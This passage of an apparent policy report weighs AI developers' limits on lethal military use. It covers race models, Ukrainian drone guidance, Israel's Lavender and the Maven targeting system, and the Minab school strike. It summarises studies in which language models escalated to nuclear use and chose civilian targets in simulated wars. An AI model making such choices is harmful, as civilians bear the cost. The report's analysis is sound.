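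An example with two teams that know each other's capabilities shows why competitors cut safety. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, the rival can overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.4, for a payoff of almost 0.4. The rival would get only 0.7 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.28, by letting the leader win, so it overtakes.

In general, with a lead of *d*, the rival gets almost *s* − *d* by overtaking and *s*(1 − *e*) by accepting defeat. The rival does better by overtaking when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader must keep its safety level at or below *d*/*e* to stay ahead. In the example, that limit is 0.5, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the limit falls to 0.17 and the chance of disaster rises to 83 percent.

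Surprisingly, information about capabilities makes the race in this model more dangerous. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), up to the maximum of 1. With two teams, *μ* at 1 and *e* at 0.6, the safety level is 0.83, so the chance of disaster is 17 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance averages 48 percent across all possible leads. Teams that know the race is close cut their precautions drastically, while teams that don't know take the same precautions as in an average race. More teams can also raise the danger. With four teams instead of two, and no capabilities known, the safety level falls from 0.83 to 0.42.

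### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz described the security dilemma in 1950. A state that arms only to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, and everyone can end up worse off even though nobody wanted a war. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when other states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

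Much military AI fits the second condition. Software that recognises ships can help a country protect its coast or sink another country's fleet. Probasco and colleagues found that many PLA requests were for ways to counter American advantages at sea and in space, and they recommended that the United States respond with deception and counter-sensing. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Pentagon planned to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025 to offset China's greater numbers. Each side can therefore truthfully describe its programme as a response to the other's.

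The two theories seem to differ on the effects of information. In a security dilemma, states arm partly because they don't know each other's intentions, so openness can calm them. In the race model, the teams already know each other's intentions, and knowing each other's capabilities makes a close race worse. Both could be true of the United States and China. The Pentagon might be reassured by proof that the PLA keeps officers in charge of its weapons, but it might shorten its testing if it had proof that Chinese models had caught up. Procurement notices prove neither, since they show only what the PLA wants.

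### How well the theories fit military procurement

The race model partly fits military procurement, because enmity between the two countries is high and testing a weapon takes time that a rival could use. But in the race model, only the first to finish wins a prize. Armed forces replace their AI models every few months, and an army can still use a system that arrives half a year late. A small lead therefore matters much less in procurement than in the race model, unless a war starts while one side is ahead or one side builds something that stops the other from catching up.

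The model also treats safety as the opposite of capability. But much of a weapon's safety is reliability, and an army has no use for a drone that attacks its own troops. A developer that keeps an unreliable AI system out of autonomous weapons may therefore be withholding nothing of military value. This objection weakens as AI systems improve. It also does not cover civilians near a target, because an army may accept a risk to them that it would not accept for its own soldiers.

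The security dilemma describes the relationship between the two governments better than a race does, because their rivalry has no finishing line. It suggests that removing limits could speed China up. If the United States fields weapons that select and attack people on their own, PLA planners will have a stronger case for doing the same, and Chinese leaders will find it easier to abandon their public commitment to human control over weapons. The published models that the Pentagon is buying from Nvidia may also help the PLA directly, as Llama did.

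There is little sign that restraint slows China down either. The PLA kept requesting commercial models in 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Department, and nothing in the known tenders suggests that Chinese officials took any notice of Anthropic's refusals.

Restrictions aimed at China itself seem more likely to slow it down. Reuters found 35 patent applications from Chinese military-linked academics that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips and 15 that mentioned Huawei's alternative. A senior PLA researcher told Reuters that US chip restrictions had affected his institution's work "to some degree". McFaul and Bresnick argue that limiting China's access to computing power would hamper the PLA because the PLA relies on models from Chinese commercial developers. If the US government is worried about the gap, it can tighten those controls without asking its own suppliers to drop their limits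 on lethal use.

The claim that restraint helps China is weak when one US developer refuses a narrow use and others will supply it. It would be much stronger if every capable US developer refused and the weapons they refused to support turned out to win battles.

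## Ukraine's drones and missile defence: what a ban on autonomous attack gives up

The war in Ukraine is the best test of whether autonomous attack wins battles, because both armies depend on drones and jam each other's radio links. Most of the small attack drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. The pilot needs a working link until impact, and a jammer breaks it by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies.

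*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why so many of these drones miss. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, so a drone often loses contact with its pilot just before it reaches the target. Hills and buildings also block the signal. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, and a truck going 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time. A drone that steers itself over the last few hundred metres avoids most of these problems.

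### How last-stage guidance works

The systems Bondar describes work in roughly four steps:

1. The pilot flies the drone by hand towards the target area. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through.
2. The pilot searches the video for a target and decides what to attack.
3. The pilot flips a switch, and the software draws a box around the target and locks on to it.
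4. The drone flies the rest of the way itself. One algorithm follows the target while another controls the flight. If the link survives, the pilot can still correct the aim slightly.

A person therefore chooses the target, and the machine takes over after the lock. The TFL-1, a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, covers the last 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. At that distance, the pilot can lock on before the drone reaches a portable jammer. If the jammer then cuts the link, the pilot can no longer call off the attack. The drone is still a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive, and Anthropic's clause allows it.

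### How much guidance improves the hit rate

The most widely quoted figures come from CSIS, which reports that self-steering raises the share of drones that hit from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. People from several Ukrainian units and companies agreed on these numbers in interviews, but they use or sell the technology and were estimating rather than counting strikes. A hit means landing within a "reasonable radius", so a tank may survive one.

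The low starting figure is as open to doubt as the high one. CSIS itself puts the hit rate of highly skilled pilots at 30–50 percent, and GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same range for manual drones in 2024. From that baseline, guidance would multiply the hit rate by between 1.4 and 2.7, not by the three to four that CSIS reports.

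Results from the front vary. Velhan, relaying Le Monde, reports that all of the first ten TFL-1 launches in one unit's tests hit their targets, but only about half of another brigade's first 20 combat strikes succeeded. The Fourth Law's chief executive claims that the module makes drones two to four times as effective, according to Litnarovych in the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. A sales pamphlet described by DroneXL (2026) gives a hit rate of "over 70%" for the American-made Bumblebee drone.

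In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology cluster, ran their first large test under a single scenario. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of the seven companies hit the target at least twice in three attempts. A system that hits 75 percent of the time would do this in about 84 percent of such tests, so the result fits CSIS's figure. But three attempts per company is a small sample, and a system that hits only half the time would also do this in half of such tests. The ministry's account does not mention jamming.

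Guidance probably at least doubles an average pilot's chance of a hit, while a very good pilot may gain little. It is worth buying either way, because the TFL-1 costs $50 to $100, less than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone, so it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 40 to 44 percent.

### What Ukraine and Russia had fielded by 2026

In 2024, Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones but bought only 10,000 with AI guidance. Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have it. It is unclear how close Ukraine came. In September 2025, the manufacturer Vyriy began mass-producing a popular FPV drone with the TFL-1 module as standard, and around 20 brigades were using the module by late 2025.

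The ministry says successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold between January and September 2026, but it has not published the number of strikes. More than 200 Ukrainian companies now make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026).

The larger change was in range. In 2026, AI guidance spread from short-range quadcopters to fixed-wing "middle strike" drones, according to the defence newsletter Trench Art. The best known is the Hornet, which can fly more than 200 km and is made by Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. A defence source told Janes, a military information company, that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most used AI guidance (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*).

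Analysts identified 130 mid-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, according to *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. Russia had its first monthly net loss of territory in years that month. Horowitz's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* also credits greater autonomy, along with longer range and success in the Black Sea. The timing is consistent with this, but Ukraine gained longer range, more drones and greater autonomy together, so we don't know how much autonomy contributed.

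Much less is publicly known about Russia. In late 2025, Ukrainian experts believed Russia was starting to mass-produce the V2U, a partly autonomous drone with a reported range of 100 km. The New York Times found that both armies had drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*.

### Locking on to a target and choosing one

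None of this shows that drones routinely choose their own targets. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, wrote that both armies' machine-learning drones still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. A source close to Perennial Autonomy told Janes that the Bumblebee's software proposes targets "which the human operator then chooses from", and that the company does not support fully autonomous selection (Rozouvan (2026), in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*).

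The same company's Hornet seems to go further. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, as saying that Ukraine can launch hundreds towards "a rough target area" over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets "as they find them". Ukraine's defence ministry maintains that a human decides on every strike. Both statements could be true if the human decision is to send the drones to a stretch of road. But a drone that then picks a truck to hit on its own is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, and Anthropic's clause would bar Claude from directing it if no operator could intervene. Operators may keep a link to some Hornets, so it is unclear how many the clause would cover.

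Autonomous target selection has military value because nobody can programme the position of a moving convoy before launch, and a pilot who has lost the video link cannot lock on to it. Long distances also make mistakes more dangerous. One expert told the Ukrainian news agency UNN that an error during a 200 km flight could turn a drone into a threat to civilians or friendly forces (*Without GPS and constant communication*).

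A ban on autonomous attack therefore takes little capability away from an army at short range, where a pilot can lock on to a target before the link fails. It takes away more at long range, and that loss grew in 2026.

### The Golden Dome argument

Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Department of War, made his public case mainly with missile defence. The Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, is meant to put US weapons in space. In a podcast reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael imagined a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers about 150 km in that time. An officer who took 30 seconds to understand the alert and approve a response would use a third of the available time.

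Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that AI might also have to distinguish warheads from decoys and choose a weapon to suit the trajectory. According to SecurityWeek, he considered autonomy low-risk in this case because the system would fire in space at an incoming weapon.

He is largely right about the risk to civilians. The hardest question in a ground attack is often whether the target is a civilian, and that question hardly arises for an object approaching from space at hypersonic speed. If the software mistakes a decoy for a warhead, it wastes an interceptor. The argument is weaker close to the ground, where Michael's other example, a laser that protects sleeping soldiers from a drone swarm, could hit a civilian aircraft.

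Air defence also often leaves time for some human approval. The Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone, is far slower than a hypersonic missile. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that Ukraine recently shot down a Shahed with an interceptor that automated 95 percent of the engagement and needed one click from its operator. Human approval is harder in a mass attack, when one operator may face dozens of drones at once. Defence Industry Europe reports that Ukraine's defence minister gave this as a reason for more autonomy.

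Anthropic denies that it would have obstructed missile defence. People familiar with its position told Semafor that it had offered an exception for missile defence, and a spokesman called it "patently false" that Amodei wanted officials to seek permission before intercepting missiles (Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm his version.

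However, Michael's own account supports Anthropic on the main point. He says the company was willing to make exceptions for both the hypersonic missile and the drone swarm attacking a base. His remaining objection was that he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. That is a fair objection to negotiating exceptions case by case, but the agreement lasted only two years, and one written exception for defence against missiles and drones would have covered both examples. The Golden Dome is a good reason to word a ban carefully, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic's ban would have left the country undefended.

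### Who makes the guidance software

Anthropic's ban gives up very little of the market for drone guidance, because these drones do not use language models. Bondar found that Ukrainian companies train small vision models on small datasets so that the models run on cheap chips inside the drone. Many start from open-source software. The suppliers are specialists such as The Fourth Law and NORDA Dynamics, and Perennial Autonomy developed the Hornet's guidance itself. A large language model would not run on such chips, and guiding a drone in its last seconds of flight does not require generating text.

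The market is also small by the standards of a leading AI developer. If Ukraine fitted a $50–100 module to a million drones a year, the makers would share $50 million to $100 million before paying for cameras and chips. Even $100 million is well under 1 percent of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Anthropic may lose slightly more through its stricter policy for ordinary customers, which stops drone makers from using Claude to write targeting software. If, hypothetically, 200 companies would each have spent $100,000 a year on Claude for this work, the policy costs Anthropic $20 million a year. In missile defence, language-model developers have a bigger role in planning, simulation and ordinary software, which the military clause allows, than in separating warheads from decoys. That has to be done within seconds, and fast, specialised models that read sensor data are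 better suited to it.

The calculation could change if general-purpose models that understand video become small enough to run on a drone. Michael seemed to have this in mind when he said he needed a partner for autonomous weapons "because someday it'll be real".

### Language models that command swarms

Swarms are the main exception, because someone has to direct many drones and language is a convenient way to do it. On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon opened the $100 million contest that Google later left. Entrants had to build an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch input into instructions for machines (Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026)). The software was meant to work with vehicles on land, at sea and in the air, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a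 $100M challenge* (2026).

Several leading developers took part in the Pentagon's drone swarm competition, on different terms. SpaceX and xAI worked on the whole project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. DroneDJ (2026) reports that OpenAI supported a bid led by Applied Intuition but limited its role to "mission control", converting instructions into digital commands without operating the drones or integrating weapons. Anthropic also submitted a proposal, during its dispute with the Pentagon (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026)).

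Anthropic presumably thought it could help command a swarm without breaking its own rule, which is possible if the model passes on orders and a person approves each attack. The Ukrainian news site Izvestia, relaying The Telegraph, described a British test in which two of eight drones scouted ahead while the others tracked a mock armoured column. The swarm waited for an operator's permission before a simulated bombing. Applied Intuition, the company OpenAI supported in the American contest, ran more than 200 test flights for the British project.

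It is hard to separate passing on an order from directing a weapon, though. Suppose a commander says, "Destroy any vehicle on this road," and the model turns that into search areas and permissions to fire. The model has then helped to launch an attack in which drones choose the targets, even though its developer did no work on the weapons themselves. OpenAI's "mission control" role would not prevent this unless the rest of the system required a person to confirm each target.

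Amodei's worry about oversight applies most directly to this kind of system. In an interview broadcast by WBUR (2026), he described a large army of drones with no human soldiers to decide "who to target, who to shoot at". A ban that covers swarms gives up more than one that covers only the guidance of single drones, because a language-model developer could sell the command software for swarms.

How much a developer gives up by banning autonomous attack is still uncertain. Swarming remains largely unproven in combat, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*, and Bondar found only small-scale experiments in Ukraine. Jamming also limits what the language model can do, since drones that lose contact with the commander must rely on the software they carry. The $100 million prize was modest for companies of this size, and losing it would hardly hurt Anthropic.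 But a developer that stays out of early trials may find it harder to win the larger contracts that follow if swarms prove useful.

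## Target selection in Gaza and Iran: what human control protects

Anthropic's two limits allow AI to recommend targets as long as a person approves each attack. In Gaza and Iran, people who approved AI-recommended targets reportedly had little time to check them or lacked important information about them.

### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

Lavender is software that Israel's military has used to find suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts of it from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) repeated the officers' figures without verifying them.

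According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data to give people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. The army chose a cut-off, and people above it became potential targets. Early in the war the list held up to 37,000 names. The Conversation describes a second program, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when a listed man went home. The army then bombed many of these men at night, while their families were in the house.

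The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent of them correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to use the lists. One officer called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the target was a man, according to the copy of the report in the AI Incident Database.

If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved every name in about 206 hours, or five weeks of ordinary shifts. An officer who confirmed only that each target was male would have missed nearly all the mistakes, including men who merely shared a militant's name.

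### Israel's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) call these reports "completely false". The table compares the officers' claims with the IDF's published account (IDF, 2024), last updated on 19 October 2026.

| Question | Anonymous officers | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A system that scores people as likely militants | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| What does a listing mean? | Enough for a strike after a brief check | Never enough by itself to identify a target |
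| Who checks? | One officer, in about 20 seconds | An analyst, then an intelligence officer; a commander decides on the strike |
| How often is it wrong? | About 10 percent of the time | No figure, but the tools "reduce the risk of errors" |
| How many civilians may die? | Up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant | A separate assessment for each strike |

The IDF and the officers directly contradict each other about the scores. The IDF told the Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict who is one. Their accounts of the other questions could both be partly true, because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. For example, the IDF requires an analyst to examine each target independently, but we can't infer from that rule how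 long each examination took.

*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), published on the legal blog Opinio Juris, points out that the IDF also does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The six insiders' accounts are substantial evidence that the checks were thin during that period. The 20-second figure is weaker evidence, since it comes from one officer describing his own habit.

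### Maven and Claude in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to US Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity. The first day's pace averaged one target every 86 seconds, although many teams worked at once and planners had prepared targets in advance.

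The Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software, was central to this. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Image-recognition models label possible targets in drone video or satellite pictures, and analysts confirm or reject the labels. The software then compares available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and a user can order the attack from the same screen.

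CSIS puts the first-day total at ten times what was possible before Maven. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the system matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but it gives no figures for wrongly chosen targets. The smaller team also has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

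Claude's role in target selection is uncertain. According to The Decoder, The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. OODA Loop says the Post relied on three anonymous sources. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude does not recommend targets directly and works more like an interface that coordinates Maven's other models. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, describes a larger role for language models in general, saying they can find patterns in thousands of detections and help develop courses of action.

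Claude therefore probably helped planners sort and interpret information, and no public evidence shows that it chose a particular target. That role can still affect who gets attacked, because a planner with little time will look hardest at whatever the software puts first.

Department policy requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One. Intelligence staff usually begin by building a database of possible targets and a list of protected sites such as schools. A specialist then matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said AI lets his planners do hours or days of work in seconds.

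### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed explanation is a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

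The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By about 2017 walls separated it from the base, and pictures from 2018 show a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. Planners fed that entry into Maven with many others, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

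The officials said Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, though the officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

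United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab school strike was a war crime. They wrote that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" the target, which Human Rights Watch describes as a duty under the laws of war. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council as having "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials wanted to withhold their findings until after the elections.

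AI did not create the false record in Minab, and planners without AI could have bombed the school on the same evidence. Similar human errors have happened before, as when a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Maven probably contributed by helping planners approve targets faster, while some planners trusted it to do a check that it was not doing. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the feature told Bloomberg that it has already found some. Better software could therefore have strengthened human control in this case.

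### What a person needs in order to control an attack

The officers who described Lavender mainly lacked time, or did not use the time they had. In Minab, the people approving the strike did not know a fact that another part of their government had recorded seven years earlier. An extra hour would have helped only if someone had used it to look at newer images or search other databases.

Full human control means that a person has enough information and time to decide on an attack or stop it, which requires much more than an approval. A developer that wanted to protect this control would have to set conditions for target recommendations, such as recent imagery or a minimum review. Those conditions would affect work the US military already does with AI every day, and the developer would probably lose far more business than it would from a ban on full autonomy.

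### The case for human control

Supporters of human control argue that people are better than AI models at telling civilians from fighters, because the distinction often depends on context. A man carrying a rifle may be a soldier, a guard at a wedding or someone trying to surrender. A person can use a general understanding of what people do and why, while a model trained on past examples may fail on a scene unlike any of them.

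Commanders also have to judge proportionality. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A machine can estimate how many people are in a building, but measurement can't determine how many of their lives a particular enemy radio station is worth. A programmer can write a fixed ratio into the software, but the software would apply it to cases the programmer never considered.

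In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer, who could not predict the act, or the commander, who did not control it, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. One answer is that a commander who releases a weapon without knowing how it will behave deserves blame for recklessness. The Minab strike is a problem for both sides, because people approved it and the Pentagon has still not publicly held anyone responsible.

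Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that letting a machine decide whom to kill denies the victims' dignity, because nothing in the process recognises them as human beings. Unlike the other arguments, this one would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. It is also the hardest to reconcile with how armies already fight, because an artillery crew firing at a map coordinate knows nothing about the people there either. Its defenders have to explain why a person deciding from a distance shows the victims more respect.

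### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the strongest reply in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that soldiers kill civilians partly because they are afraid, exhausted or angry. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait to be shot at before it fires. Arkin cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He claimed only that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, not that they would be perfect.

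If he is right, a ban on autonomous weapons would lead to more civilian deaths. The arguments about distinguishing civilians and judging proportionality would then partly support using these weapons, and the main reasons to keep a person in control would be responsibility and dignity.

Whether a machine wrongly fires on fewer cars than soldiers do depends heavily on how often it operates in conditions it was not built for. Suppose soldiers at checkpoints wrongly fire on 5 of every 100 suspicious cars, while a machine wrongly fires on 2 in familiar conditions and 50 in unfamiliar ones, such as a dust storm or a local festival. If a share *q* of cars arrives in unfamiliar conditions, the machine wrongly fires on 2(1 − *q*) + 50*q* of every 100 cars, which is below 5 only when *q* is less than about 6 percent. Identical machines also make the same mistake at every checkpoint at once, whereas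 one frightened soldier's mistake usually affects only one.

The comparison should also include a soldier who gets the machine's advice but makes the decision. If the soldier and machine together do better than either alone, Arkin's argument supports giving soldiers better tools, which a developer could supply without dropping a ban on autonomous attack. But they do better together only if the soldier notices when the machine is wrong.

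### Tests of people who supervise AI

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former US defence officials, tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI tool and could change their answer.

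People with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted the tool. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. The pattern fits the reports about Central Command, where Maven had spread quickly to many new users. It also suggests training could help, although people with more AI knowledge may differ in other ways.

The participants were members of the public looking at a screen, with no lives at stake, so the study can't be used to estimate how often trained officers would approve a bad target. There is some evidence from real weapons that trained crews have the same problem. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. Its crew fired and killed both airmen, although a person had the power to stop the attack.

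This evidence weakens the assumption that human approval will catch a model's errors, so it is a reason to worry about AI target recommendations as well as autonomous weapons. It does not measure how reliable language models are.

### Tests of language models in simulated wars

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced what it would do, and chose an action from a scale ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, and no model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent's demands. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

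Nobody plans to let a chatbot command a nuclear arsenal, and the models may have treated the exercise as a game to win. Deciding whether to escalate a war is also very different from deciding whether a truck is military. How the models' behavior changed under deadlines matters more for weapons, because it means a model can behave well in one test and quite differently when one condition changes. An army that tested a weapon without time pressure could get a misleading result.

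Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose what to strike in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three models chose some civilian objects, in breach of the rule that attackers must distinguish them from military ones. The breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 percent.

These were general-purpose models without military training, and two of them dated from 2024. An army would normally add a list of protected sites and block strikes on them. That would have prevented many of the breaches Drinkall reported, but it would not have saved the school in Minab if the list relied on the same outdated record.

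Neither experiment shows whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 214 national security experts with several older OpenAI models in a simulated US–China crisis. The experts and the models agreed on much of the overall strategy but differed significantly on particular actions, and the results do not establish which group was right.

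This research moderately supports Amodei's claim that current models are too unreliable for lethal autonomy. The models behaved inconsistently and sometimes chose unlawful targets, which is a good reason not to let them attack unsupervised. But the tests used text descriptions, and newer models may do better. The results also provide little evidence about the small vision models that guide Ukraine's drones. A direct test would compare how often a current model and trained soldiers chose civilian targets when given the same sensor data under jamming and time pressure.

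## Rules that bind every supplier: US directives, bills and weapons treaties

A developer that drops a limit gains business only while its rivals keep theirs. In the example with two suppliers, the only one to drop its limit won the whole contract. A rule that forbids the disputed use for everyone removes this advantage, so a developer no longer has to choose between its limit and its sales.

Such a rule can bind the buyer instead of the sellers. If Congress forbade the Department of War to use fully autonomous weapons, no developer could win a contract by offering to run one. The ban would apply even under an "any lawful use" term, because the banned use would no longer be lawful. Rosen notes that Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum gave the Department 180 days to put that term into all its contracts. A new statute should therefore now apply to nearly every supplier without renegotiation.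 OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where law or policy requires human control, and the statute might supply the clear requirement it now lacks.

A legal limit protects a developer only from competitors that also have to follow it. The Pentagon does not rely on Chinese developers for its language models, so a US statute would be enough to end an American developer's disadvantage at home. The statute would not restrain the Chinese military, so the United States as a whole would bear any military disadvantage, and only an agreement that China and Russia also kept could remove it.

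### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump has moved in the opposite direction, towards barring all suppliers from imposing limits. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he issued on 5 June, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

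He also ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, including contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products". The memorandum's text is slightly narrower, because one refusal is not obviously a repeated pattern and a clause like Anthropic's doesn't give a developer the technical ability to block anything. But few developers would want to rely on that narrower reading after what happened to Anthropic.

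The memorandum is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack, so it can presumably block a request, which looks like a capability to "prevent use". The Department could resolve this by reading the phrase as covering only a shutdown of the whole system, or by requiring OpenAI to change its filters on request, as Google reportedly agreed to do. In February the Department seemed willing to accept limits in software as long as they stayed out of the contract. Since June, its officials have had a presidential order they could use against limits in either software or contracts.

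A ban on supplier limits requires every supplier to offer the same terms, as a ban on autonomous weapons would, so no supplier can win business by allowing uses that its rivals refuse. But under a ban on supplier limits, a developer that has a limit must drop it or leave the market.

The memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed on 3 September, but the Department does not seem to have published a new version by late November. After the update, the Department must review the directive every year. Some of the new policy may stay secret, since the memorandum provides for a classified annex. Trump also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its guidance, which included a list of prohibited uses.

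The Department plans to buy far more autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the administration has requested $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative in fiscal 2027. Congress had not approved the money by mid-November. Most of it would presumably go to hardware, but even 1 percent of the request would be more than five times the prize in the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest. A developer that bans autonomous attack could soon be giving up much more revenue than it does today.

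### The bills in Congress

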